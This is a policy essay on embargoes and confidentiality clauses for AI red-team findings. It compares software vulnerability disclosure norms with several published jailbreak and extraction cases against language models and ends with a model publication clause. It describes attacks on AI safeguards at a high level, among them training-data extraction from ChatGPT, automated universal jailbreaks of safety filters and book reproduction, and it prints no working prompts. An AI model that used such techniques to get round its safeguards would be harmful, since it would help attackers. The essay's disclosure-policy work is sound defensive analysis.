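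Sponsored medical research tends to favour the sponsor, and publication clauses are only one possible explanation. Companies may also pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, or compare their drug with a weak alternative. The medical literature shows that restrictive clauses are common and that papers seldom mention them, but not how much of the tendency they cause.

### What carries over to AI

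AI reports, like drug papers, include little information about the terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 for how fully they described different parts of the process. Thirteen gave no information about the testers' access and resources, and seventeen gave none about how the organisers selected and paid the testers. No report got full marks for either.

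Nobody could currently repeat the Kasenda study for AI. Ethics committees keep the protocols of drug trials, including trials that never lead to a paper, so researchers can compare the plan with the publication years later. AI testing has no such archive. Most contracts are confidential, and no outside body records which tests were started.

The medical results may not carry over to AI, however, mainly because re-testing is much easier there. Half of the trials in the Kasenda study planned for 318 patients or more, and a rival team would have needed to recruit its own. Anyone with an account can attack a public chatbot, and FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how little this costs for the weakest products. Other testers can therefore find the same flaw even if a contract stops one from publishing it.

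In the example with 40 findings, the developer held back seven severe findings and three mild ones. If independent researchers later rediscover and publish half of each group, the share of published findings that are severe rises from 10% to about 19%. If they rediscover everything, it returns to 25%. But severe flaws are probably harder to find again, since some take experts many hours or need deep access. If researchers rediscover 80% of the withheld mild findings and 20% of the severe ones, the share rises to 13%.

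Re-testing also can't recover a result from a snapshot that the developer never released, or from a model that is no longer available. Terms that forbid attacks on public models discourage the people who could correct the literature. Re-testing therefore helps most with simple jailbreaks of popular products, which hobbyists would probably have found anyway.

Publishing attacks on AI models also carries different risks from publishing drug trials. A paper showing that an expensive drug works no better than a cheap one mainly hurts the company that sells it, while a paper with a working jailbreak can help an attacker. A demand to publish every result in full therefore makes less sense for AI than for medicine.

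## Do embargoes on attack results make anyone safer?

Embargoes on attack results probably do protect users in some cases, mainly when an attack is new, hard to find and possible to fix within weeks. The argument for them has three premises:

1. Publishing an attack helps people who want to misuse the model.
2. A delay gives the developer time to fix the flaw.
3. The fix lasts, so the attack no longer works when the public reads about it.

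The argument also assumes that attackers won't find the flaw themselves during the delay. If they do, the embargo leaves customers and other developers unaware of a flaw that attackers already know about.

Any of these assumptions can fail for a jailbreak. Researchers have much more data on the same questions for ordinary software, but its flaws differ from jailbreaks in some important ways.

### How much does publication help attackers?

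The best support for delay comes from Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), which compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets. The total volume of attacks didn't change, but earlier attacks are worse because fewer users are protected when they happen.

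Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. When a vendor patched a flaw that the public hadn't known about, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, probably because attackers study the patch to work out the flaw and then attack users who haven't installed it.

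After a software flaw is patched, attackers can study the patch and exploit the flaw on systems that haven't been updated. This is unlikely with a closed AI model, because attackers can't inspect the developer's fix, and it reaches every customer of the developer's own service as soon as the developer switches it on. So there is less reason to keep a jailbreak secret after the fix than there is with a software flaw. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

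The effect of an embargo also depends on how much of the attack a report reveals. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, argues in its policy FAQ that disclosing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because a typical report describes only one part of a longer attack and anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument doesn't apply to a jailbreak prompt, which anyone can paste into a chat window.

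Withholding details works better when an attack is difficult to reproduce from a general description. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against filters at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute published the general idea but withheld some details and all the code. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

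Publishing an attack also helps attackers less when they already have many techniques to use. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which estimates the cost of breaking each model, relies on 67 techniques that the testers mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), says that of 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

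Publishing another trick for attacking Grok 4.5 would give attackers little they don't already have. A new method that broke Fable 5 would be far more useful to them. The safety case for an embargo is therefore strongest for the best-defended models, but outsiders would also learn the most from a successful attack on those models.

### What deadlines have done for software

Keeping a flaw secret can delay the fix that the secrecy is meant to allow time for. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT, which coordinates reports of software flaws, and from the security site SecurityFocus. They found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

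A rough calculation shows how this affects the case for secrecy. Suppose b attackers already know about a flaw and publication would raise the number to a. The developer takes F days on average to fix a published flaw and 2.5F days to fix a secret one. Multiplying attackers by days gives a crude measure of the danger to users:

- publish at once: a × F
- keep it secret until the fix: b × 2.5F

Suppose a flaw takes 10 days to fix if it is published and 25 days if it is kept secret. Secrecy is then safer only if publication would multiply the number of attackers who know about the flaw by more than 2.5. If two attackers know about it already, secrecy allows 50 attacker-days of exposure (two attackers for 25 days each). If publication would bring the number of attackers to 20, it would allow 200 attacker-days, and secrecy is much safer. If publication would bring the number only to four, it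 would allow 40, and publication is slightly safer.

This treats all attackers as equally dangerous and ignores what customers could do with a warning. It also assumes that AI developers respond to publicity as software vendors did in the 2010 study, which may not be true.

An embargo with a deadline is meant to keep the pressure of publicity on the vendor without giving attackers the details straight away. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this trade-off and points out that the length of the protected period affects the quality of a patch as well as its speed. A deadline can therefore be too short if it leads the vendor to rush out a bad fix.

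The best-known deadline is Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If not, the team publishes on day 90, though a vendor that promises a patch within another 14 days can get an extension. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

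The researchers had previously let vendors set the timing, and did so for more than a decade. According to Project Zero, many fixes took over six months and some never came. The results under the deadline look much better. The team counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it introduced the extension, and July 2025:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed it within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
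| Vendor fixed it during the extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Project Zero published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. These figures come from the team that wrote the policy and have no control group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

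Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Anyone can then see whether the vendor meets the deadline. On 3 November 2026, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports from that year. Vendors had closed half of them within 42 days and only three after day 90. Six more reports were overdue and unfixed, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

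An AI tester could make the same kind of announcement, for example that it reported a universal jailbreak of a named model on 1 March and will publish the details on 30 May. An attacker would learn that a jailbreak exists but not how it works. A company that relies on the model's safeguards could add its own checks in the meantime.

Ninety days may be the wrong period for a jailbreak. A developer can adjust a filter quickly, and SecureBio received updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after reporting a weakness. Retraining a model takes much longer. Project Zero has extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines for hard cases, including one to 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. So a fixed date can allow rare exceptions without letting the vendor decide every delay.

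### What AI developers fixed during embargoes

Four published cases show how differently embargoes can turn out.

| Attack result | Developer told | Published | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reveals its training data | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | ChatGPT refused the published prompt |
| Closed models reveal part of their design | Date not given | March 2024 | Mitigations were in place |
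| Four models reproduce copyrighted books | 9 September 2025 | January 2026 | The attack still worked on some systems |
| Automated jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters | At least six weeks before publication | February 2026 | Both companies had specific mitigations |

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than ten thousand passages that ChatGPT had memorised (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). Some of the material was personal. One answer included a real email address and phone number, according to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The team told OpenAI about the attack and waited 90 days before publishing.

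OpenAI had blocked the published prompt by then. When a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. But *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that The Decoder's own test still had some success with a version of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A developer's fix to its own product doesn't necessarily reach every company that offers the same model.

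The researchers also distinguished blocking an exploit from fixing a vulnerability. A filter could block the one prompt used in the exploit, but the model had still memorised its training data and could still be pushed into repeating it. In 2025 an updated version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues), reported two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other products.

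The embargo had a downside for customers too. The 2023 paper advised companies not to train and deploy language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. A hospital planning to train a model on patient records that September would have wanted this advice immediately and could have followed it without knowing the prompt.

The fix seems to have been more complete in the 2024 case, which concerned the hidden dimensions of closed models. Carlini and colleagues worked with the developers of the affected products so that mitigations were in place before publication. They also sent advance copies to companies that might be vulnerable, even when they couldn't confirm it. This is close to how embargoes are supposed to improve safety, though the attack relied on a specific API feature, which is easier to change than a model's general behaviour.

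The embargo on the book results achieved much less. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. They told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. All but xAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Anthropic's chat application no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the researchers don't link its removal to their report. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

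Two of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, hadn't needed a jailbreak. It is also hard to see whom the delay protected. Someone who wants to read Harry Potter can get it more easily elsewhere, but the finding could matter a great deal in copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In two US cases, the judges had noted that the plaintiffs hadn't brought compelling evidence that the models could produce legally recognisable copies. The researchers chose the 90 days themselves, and there is no sign that a developer used the delay for legal advantage. But a developer that could impose an embargo might want to use it that way.

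### How long do fixes last?

The filter attack that UK AISI published in February 2026 is the hardest case for the claim that fixes keep working. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the full paper, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had reproduced the attack with the institute's help and were working on defences. But UK AISI doubted that either company could stop it just by improving the filters, because the attack was a general way of finding jailbreaks rather than a single jailbreak.

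Three months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the attack still got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology queries past Anthropic's latest deployed filter on three Claude models. This doesn't show that Anthropic failed to protect its customers, because the test measured a filter that judges one exchange at a time, while UK AISI had recommended watching for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. The institute had also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access after so many blocked queries.

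If UK AISI had waited for a lasting fix to the filter itself, it might still have been waiting in May. It published what other developers needed to know and withheld the attack strings, so the lack of a lasting fix did less harm than it would have with a full release.

Simpler jailbreaks often have the same problem. Timm and colleagues expected exact prompts from public sources to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, but the underlying techniques still worked when the testers wrote new versions. Their expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

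Even so, lasting improvement is possible. The same tests found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. Timm and colleagues attribute good results to several layers of defence and think the weaker developers could copy methods their competitors have already described publicly. Their main obstacle is probably a lack of investment, which a longer embargo on each new jailbreak wouldn't change.

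These published cases may not be typical. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher describes finding, reporting and helping to fix attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The researcher adds that progress on jailbreaks is hard to follow from outside. If quick and complete fixes mostly happen in private, the public cases make embargoes look less effective than they are.

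### Who else finds the flaw?

Other people found the same flaw in both of the earlier AI cases. Several researchers came across the trick behind the ChatGPT attack in early August 2023, weeks before OpenAI heard about it, and at least one posted about it publicly. According to Nasr and colleagues, none of them realised that the strange output was training data. The embargo therefore did more to hide what the output was than to hide the trick. In 2024 a separate team found the same design leak at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues.

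AI tools may be making it more common for different people to find the same software flaw. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes Jeremy Stanley, a fellow member of an open-source security mailing list, who was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with an AI model and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Dahlman (2026) notes in the same discussion that the list already limits embargoes to 14 days. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* similarly reports advice that researchers push for deadlines shorter than 90 days.

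The right length for an embargo depends on how quickly others are likely to find the flaw. If there is a hypothetical 10% chance each month that someone else finds it, the chance over 90 days is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the monthly chance is 50%, the risk is about 88% over 90 days and about 28% over 14 days. One standard period therefore can't suit every jailbreak. A hobbyist's trick probably warrants an embargo of only days, while an attack that took a government team months to develop can reasonably stay secret for longer.

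An embargo can also leave users exposed when a jailbreak works on several developers' models. If the tester may tell only one developer, the others can't protect their users from an attacker who finds the same method. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports Carlini's complaint that AI has no settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw. A flaw in a model's API can affect the developer and every company that builds on the API.

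Telling everyone privately also has drawbacks. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. After finding a jailbreak, a tester could reasonably warn the few developers whose models it has confirmed to be vulnerable, but a confidentiality clause may prevent even that.

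### What a developer may fear besides attackers

A developer can have good reasons to worry about its reputation. A journalist may report that someone has "broken" a model when the jailbreak produced one rude answer, or when it worked only on an old snapshot. Such a report would misinform customers and might benefit a competitor with worse safeguards. A short period for checking facts, with space for the developer's reply, would deal with most of these problems.

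Leaks to rivals are also a legitimate concern, but an embargo is a poor remedy because a filter's design may still be valuable after the embargo ends. Redacting the design protects it for longer and lets the rest of the report appear sooner.

If a tester breaks an early snapshot and the developer fixes the flaw before release, a launch-day report that leaves out the fix would be unfair, so it makes sense to publish the result and the fix together. But customers also decide at launch whether to use the product. If the flaw is still there, holding back the result until a few weeks later protects sales by keeping customers from learning about the flaw before they decide.

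The risk of embarrassment also helps make deadlines work, because vendors would rather release a patch than see an unpatched flaw made public. An agreement that removes all of that risk takes away this incentive to fix flaws. But a developer that expects unfair headlines may stop inviting testers, and then nobody outside will find the flaws in its unreleased models.

Willis acknowledged that early announcements could bring unwelcome attention to vendors when only they can fix the flaws in their products. Developers of closed models are mostly in that position. Willis thought the benefits outweighed this inconvenience, but the main benefit he saw was warning the companies that pass a vendor's fixes on to users. Fewer companies do this for closed models, although the Azure case shows that some do.

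### Four tests of an embargo

Contracts rarely state a motive, and a developer may have several. The terms still show whether an embargo is limited to what safety requires. Four questions help to separate the motives:

1. Does it end at a fix or on a fixed date?
2. Does it cover conclusions or only methods?
3. Does it treat favourable and unfavourable results alike?
4. Who decides when it ends?

An embargo meant to protect users should end when the developer fixes the flaw, or after a fixed period, such as 90 days, if the developer hasn't fixed it. Without that limit, a jailbreak with no lasting fix could stay secret indefinitely. When the period ends, a tester can publish the attack's success rate but withhold a prompt that still works, as UK AISI did with its attack strings.

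Attackers mainly need the method of an attack rather than the finding that it worked. A short delay in publishing that finding can still be reasonable, because publication shows attackers which model is weak, but a permanent ban on revealing that any jailbreak worked is much harder to justify as a safety measure.

Equal treatment of failed and successful attacks should apply to the conclusions, because a failed attack usually leaves no working prompt to withhold. If a developer may announce at launch that outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a tester who did find one should be able to announce that on the same terms. A developer that calls a reported jailbreak harmless has little reason to delay its publication. Project Zero applies the same reasoning to software and publishes the details of a flaw at once when the vendor declines to fix it.

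The table applies the tests to two real sets of terms: Project Zero's policy and the publication excerpt from OpenAI's 2025 tester contracts.

| Test | Project Zero's policy | OpenAI's publication excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| When secrecy ends | 30 days after a timely fix, or on day 90 without one | When OpenAI has released the model and approved the text, or has given written permission earlier |
| What stays secret | Technical details only | Results and outputs from the unreleased model, including conclusions |
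| Favourable and unfavourable results | Quick fixes and missed deadlines both appear on the public tracker | Testers need approval for both, while OpenAI can publish its own summary |
| Who decides | Project Zero, under a published rule | OpenAI |

Project Zero's policy fits the safety argument closely. OpenAI's excerpt doesn't, and its timing is especially hard to explain as protection for users. Before release, the public can't use the model, so a jailbreak endangers few people unless it also works on other models or survives until launch. The excerpt lifts confidentiality at release, when the same jailbreak could be dangerous, whether or not OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

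OpenAI could still use its approval right to withhold only working jailbreaks. It may have written the excerpt mainly to protect product plans and trade secrets, which are ordinary commercial interests, and a broad clause can also be the easiest for a lawyer to draft. The secrecy terms of OpenAI's biology bounties do worse on the second test because they cover all findings about models that are already public.

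The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Project Zero usually studies products that anyone can obtain and so can set its own terms. UK AISI's filter attack is a closer comparison, since the institute works with both companies. It gave them at least six weeks, then named them and published its success rates while they were still working on defences. Outsiders can't tell whether either company could have stopped publication, so they can apply the first two tests to this case but not the last.

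## Which terms would protect both secrets and independent findings?

Better terms than those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts would let the developer keep a filter's design secret, keep a working jailbreak prompt away from attackers, and let the tester decide whether to publish the success rate. Developers have agreed to looser terms over time. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By 2026 it was publishing a report on four developers that none of them could veto.

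### The proposals and their authors

Researchers without contracts first asked for protection from punishment. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. According to Stanford HAI, they argued that people who look for flaws in ordinary software can rely on company promises, settled disclosure norms and safeguards from the US Department of Justice, while people who test AI for safety have nothing comparable. Longpre and colleagues divided the safe harbour into a legal part, which protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical part, which protects their accounts, for example by letting a university vet researchers or giving banned researchers a proper appeal.

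A safe harbour helps someone who attacks a public model through an ordinary account. It doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models or cancel a developer's right to approve publication if the tester has agreed to it. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues added proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing each report to every company the flaw may affect. Contracts that let a tester warn only one developer would have to change for the shared system to work.

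Testing organisations wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. They released it in 2025 through a new network of independent testers, whose launch event appears in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Its 26 authors include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard requires that payment not depend on the results, that testers choose their own methods, and that they disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also covers the tester's identity, the scope of the test, limits on access and constraints on publication. This description leaves unclear whether AEF-1 restricts publication constraints or only requires testers to disclose them. If it only requires disclosure, a developer could keep a full right to approve publication and still comply.

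*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, proposing that auditors check a developer's safety claims against confidential evidence. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once ran policy research at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. Auditors would use a four-level scale to rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions.

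AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* both come from people with an interest in the outcome. Many work for organisations that would gain work or access if developers accepted the proposals, and none lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation. About half of AEF-1's authors also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

Industry guidance focuses on the quality of the test. The executive summary of the Frontier Model Forum's report lists three uses for outside assessments: building confidence in a developer's safety claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing expertise. A confidential report could serve all three. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the company playbook's call for testers to disclose how they ran a test, but its list of what to disclose doesn't include who could remove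 material from the report.

Governments haven't filled the gap. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, issued guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators. The guidance excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards, so it provides no common rules for the testers most likely to find a jailbreak.

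### Grounds for removal, and a deadline

Listing the permitted grounds for refusal is the simplest way to stop a developer from refusing a text because it is embarrassing. Guidance from the Canadian institute, published by ISED, lists three acceptable reasons for withholding details: publication could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test for later use. Illinois' new audit law has a longer list that includes trade secrets and national security but, like the Canadian list, leaves out reputation.

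Developers can reasonably reply that nobody can list every danger in advance. A list written for chatbots might miss a method for hijacking thousands of AI agents at once. Adding a general ground such as "serious harm to others" would cover most surprises, but one as broad as "confidential information" would again let developers block independent findings. The developer should also have to explain why each passage it wants removed meets one of the listed grounds. Otherwise, it could claim "trade secret" for every paragraph.

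A tester who needs OpenAI's written approval can't publish if OpenAI doesn't reply. Treating silence as consent would solve this. It wouldn't be a heavy burden on OpenAI in most cases, since the company cleared METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within five days.

If a developer's silence counts as consent, a working method for evading a biology filter could become public because a lawyer was on holiday. Missing the deadline should therefore allow publication of ordinary text but not of the dangerous details, which a responsible tester would leave out anyway. A deadline also tempts a busy developer to object to everything on the last day. Requiring the developer to give reasons makes that more work, though it won't prevent it altogether.

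### Conclusions without their evidence

The most valuable freedom for a tester is to publish a conclusion even when the developer has removed the evidence for it. Readers then have to trust the tester, and a developer that disputes the conclusion may be unable to show why without revealing its own secrets. A right of reply would help the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting companies correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, and recording the responses so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. It also proposes that another auditor with the unredacted report should be able to repeat the key steps. This would give readers a better check than trust alone, but only if the developer gives a second auditor access.

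In a useful variation on the proposal, a developer that insists on writing the public version itself could publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. OpenAI already shows testers its summaries to confirm the facts, but an accurate summary can still leave out the most important fact. An auditor who must vouch for the summary's fairness can refuse if that happens. Refusal works only if readers expect the statement and notice when it is missing.

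The developer may also withhold evidence from the tester as well as the public. Financial auditors who can't get the records they need may qualify their opinion or decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI auditors should likewise draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. A contract should at least let the tester report that it asked for evidence and didn't get it.

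A redaction statement takes little effort to write and would improve almost any of the contracts discussed so far. METR has shown that testers can write them. The developer can best explain why it removed something, and the tester can best judge whether the removal matters, so a good statement needs input from both. The main objection is that describing a secret can reveal it. For example, an attacker who reads "We removed the language in which the filter fails" would know to try different languages. A less specific statement, such as "We removed one detail about the filter, to prevent misuse", avoids this and still gives readers enough information.

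### Someone to settle disputes

A developer may claim that a paragraph contains a trade secret when the tester thinks it is only embarrassing. They can't argue about it in public without publishing the paragraph. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending such disagreements to arbitration or, once one exists, to a body that sets standards for auditors. The proposed body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

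Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the final appeal against a redaction goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may well be fair, but it belongs to the organisation that requested the redaction.

An outside arbiter would be more independent but harder to find. The person needs to understand both jailbreaks and trade secrets and be trustworthy with each, and shouldn't own shares in the developer or a rival, as many AI experts do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and the same rule would make sense for an arbiter. Until a permanent body exists, the two sides could name a retired judge and a technical adviser in the contract. They should choose before the test starts, because afterwards each will want someone likely to agree with them.

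### Open terms and continued access

Publishing the terms is the easiest of these changes. It lets readers judge how much freedom a tester had, and it lets other testers ask for the same treatment. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that standard terms would also make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. It accepts that the scope of an audit may often have to stay private, but recommends telling the public who did the work, when, why and how. A developer may worry that a concession to one trusted tester will become the minimum everyone demands. That is a commercial reason for secrecy, but readers have a strong interest in seeing the terms.

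A promise not to retaliate is harder to write. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers don't have to wait for legislation. They can publish permission to test, name a place to report flaws and promise not to punish researchers who find them. The paper also says this protection should require testers to follow responsible disclosure, avoid stealing or misusing sensitive information and, if a dispute arises, show that they kept to the rules. Without such conditions, a criminal could claim protection by posing as a researcher. The paper also warns against leaving a gap in which neither developer nor auditor is liable for harm.

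A developer that dislikes a report can retaliate in ways that are less visible than a ban or a lawsuit. It can decline to renew the contract, give the tester less time with the next model or answer the tester's questions more slowly. A contract can't force a company to keep working with someone forever, and some testers deserve to lose their access because their work is poor. Requiring the developer to give written reasons for ending access early, and letting the tester publish them, would discourage the worst cases but do little about a developer that waits for the contract to end.

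### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to protecting publication. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers show they comply with the AI Act. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the Code requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access.

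In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting user data and following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The limit can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

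The Code combines a deadline, a narrow exception and a ban on retaliation. But these promises appear in its passage on monitoring models after release, and the developer selects the evaluators under published criteria. The promises don't clearly cover someone who tests an unreleased snapshot under a private contract, or a hobbyist with an ordinary account. The exception could cover many universal jailbreaks, which are the findings a developer would most want to delay.

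A regulator with enough access could check a developer's secrets for itself. A draft EU act would give the Commission access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, along with any level of access the developer gives its own employees. In its April 2026 comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this because tests through an API can't identify some risks. But the Commission's access wouldn't give an outside tester permission to publish.

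American state laws mostly require developers to report that outside testing took place.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty concerning outside testers | Tester's right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Give some evaluators free access | Limited protection for selected evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summarise how far outside evaluators were involved | None |
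| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Summarise how far outside evaluators were involved | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | The same summary, plus a yearly audit with a redacted public report | None |

A developer could satisfy the summary requirement by saying in one sentence that two outside firms tested the model for biological risk, without adding that one of them broke its safeguards. The same report must, however, separately summarise the results of the developer's own risk assessments. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement like Illinois's, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California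 nor New York requires independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the most detailed rules on redaction, which apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor's report describes any material departures from the act's requirements, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer then publishes the report and may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow.

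The act combines a list of grounds for redaction with a redaction statement, but it omits two of the other design choices. The developer makes the redactions, and the act provides no arbiter. The developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality, and nothing in the act lets the auditor publish independently or tell the public that a redaction was unjustified.

The state also has limited access. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and their right to request access is subject to the same permitted redactions. An official who sees only the redacted version would struggle to prove that a redaction was unnecessary. The attorney general can sue a developer that publishes a non-compliant document. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue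 threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The act's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and outside testers don't obviously qualify. Members of the public can report such incidents to the state, but a jailbreak found in a test usually doesn't count, because most of the act's definitions of an incident require actual harm. The act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful. A developer that described a failed biology safeguard as a success could break that rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

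### A clause in plain words

The following clause combines the seven choices. The periods are suggestions, and a lawyer would need to add definitions.

1. The tester may publish its findings. It sends the developer the text at least 20 days beforehand.
2. Within those 20 days, the developer may require the removal of specific passages that contain (a) details that would help someone cause serious harm, (b) trade secrets, (c) personal data or (d) anything the law forbids the tester to publish. It gives a reason for each removal. Embarrassment is not a reason.
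3. If the developer doesn't reply in time, the tester may publish, but still leaves out anything in (a), (c) or (d).
4. The developer may not remove the tester's conclusions: which model it attacked, whether the safeguards failed, how often, under what conditions and how serious the failure is. If the attack could cause serious harm, the developer may delay these conclusions until the tester confirms a fix or for 45 days after the tester reported the attack, whichever is sooner.
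5. The report states what kinds of material are missing, on which grounds and whether this affects the conclusions. The developer may add a short reply.
6. An arbiter named in this contract settles disputes within 14 days and may extend the delay in point 4 once, by up to 45 days. The tester may publish the undisputed parts in the meantime.
7. Either side may publish these terms. The developer will not sue the tester, withhold payment or reduce access because of a finding.

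With the one extension, a conclusion can be delayed by at most 90 days, the same as Google Project Zero's standard deadline for software. Under point 4, the conclusion then becomes public even if the flaw remains, but the method stays out of the report for as long as it could help someone cause serious harm.

### A dangerous jailbreak and an embarrassing song

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in a public model on 1 June. One prompt gets usable answers to 46 of 50 forbidden biology questions. The tester reports it and sends a draft the same day.

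The developer asks the tester to remove the prompt, the questions, the model's answers, a paragraph on the general technique and the success rate. The first three clearly fall under ground (a), and the tester removes them. The two sides disagree about the paragraph, so it goes to the arbiter, who allows a general description but cuts a sentence naming the step that confuses the filter. The success rate is a conclusion, so the developer can delay its publication but not remove it.

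If the tester confirms a fix on 25 June, it can publish that day, with results from before and after the fix. If no fix works, the conclusions appear on 16 July, or by 30 August if the arbiter grants the extension. Readers learn that one prompt unlocked answers to 46 of 50 questions, which model it worked on, and whether the flaw remains. They also learn that the tester withheld the method to prevent misuse. A hospital or laboratory using the model can then add its own checks.

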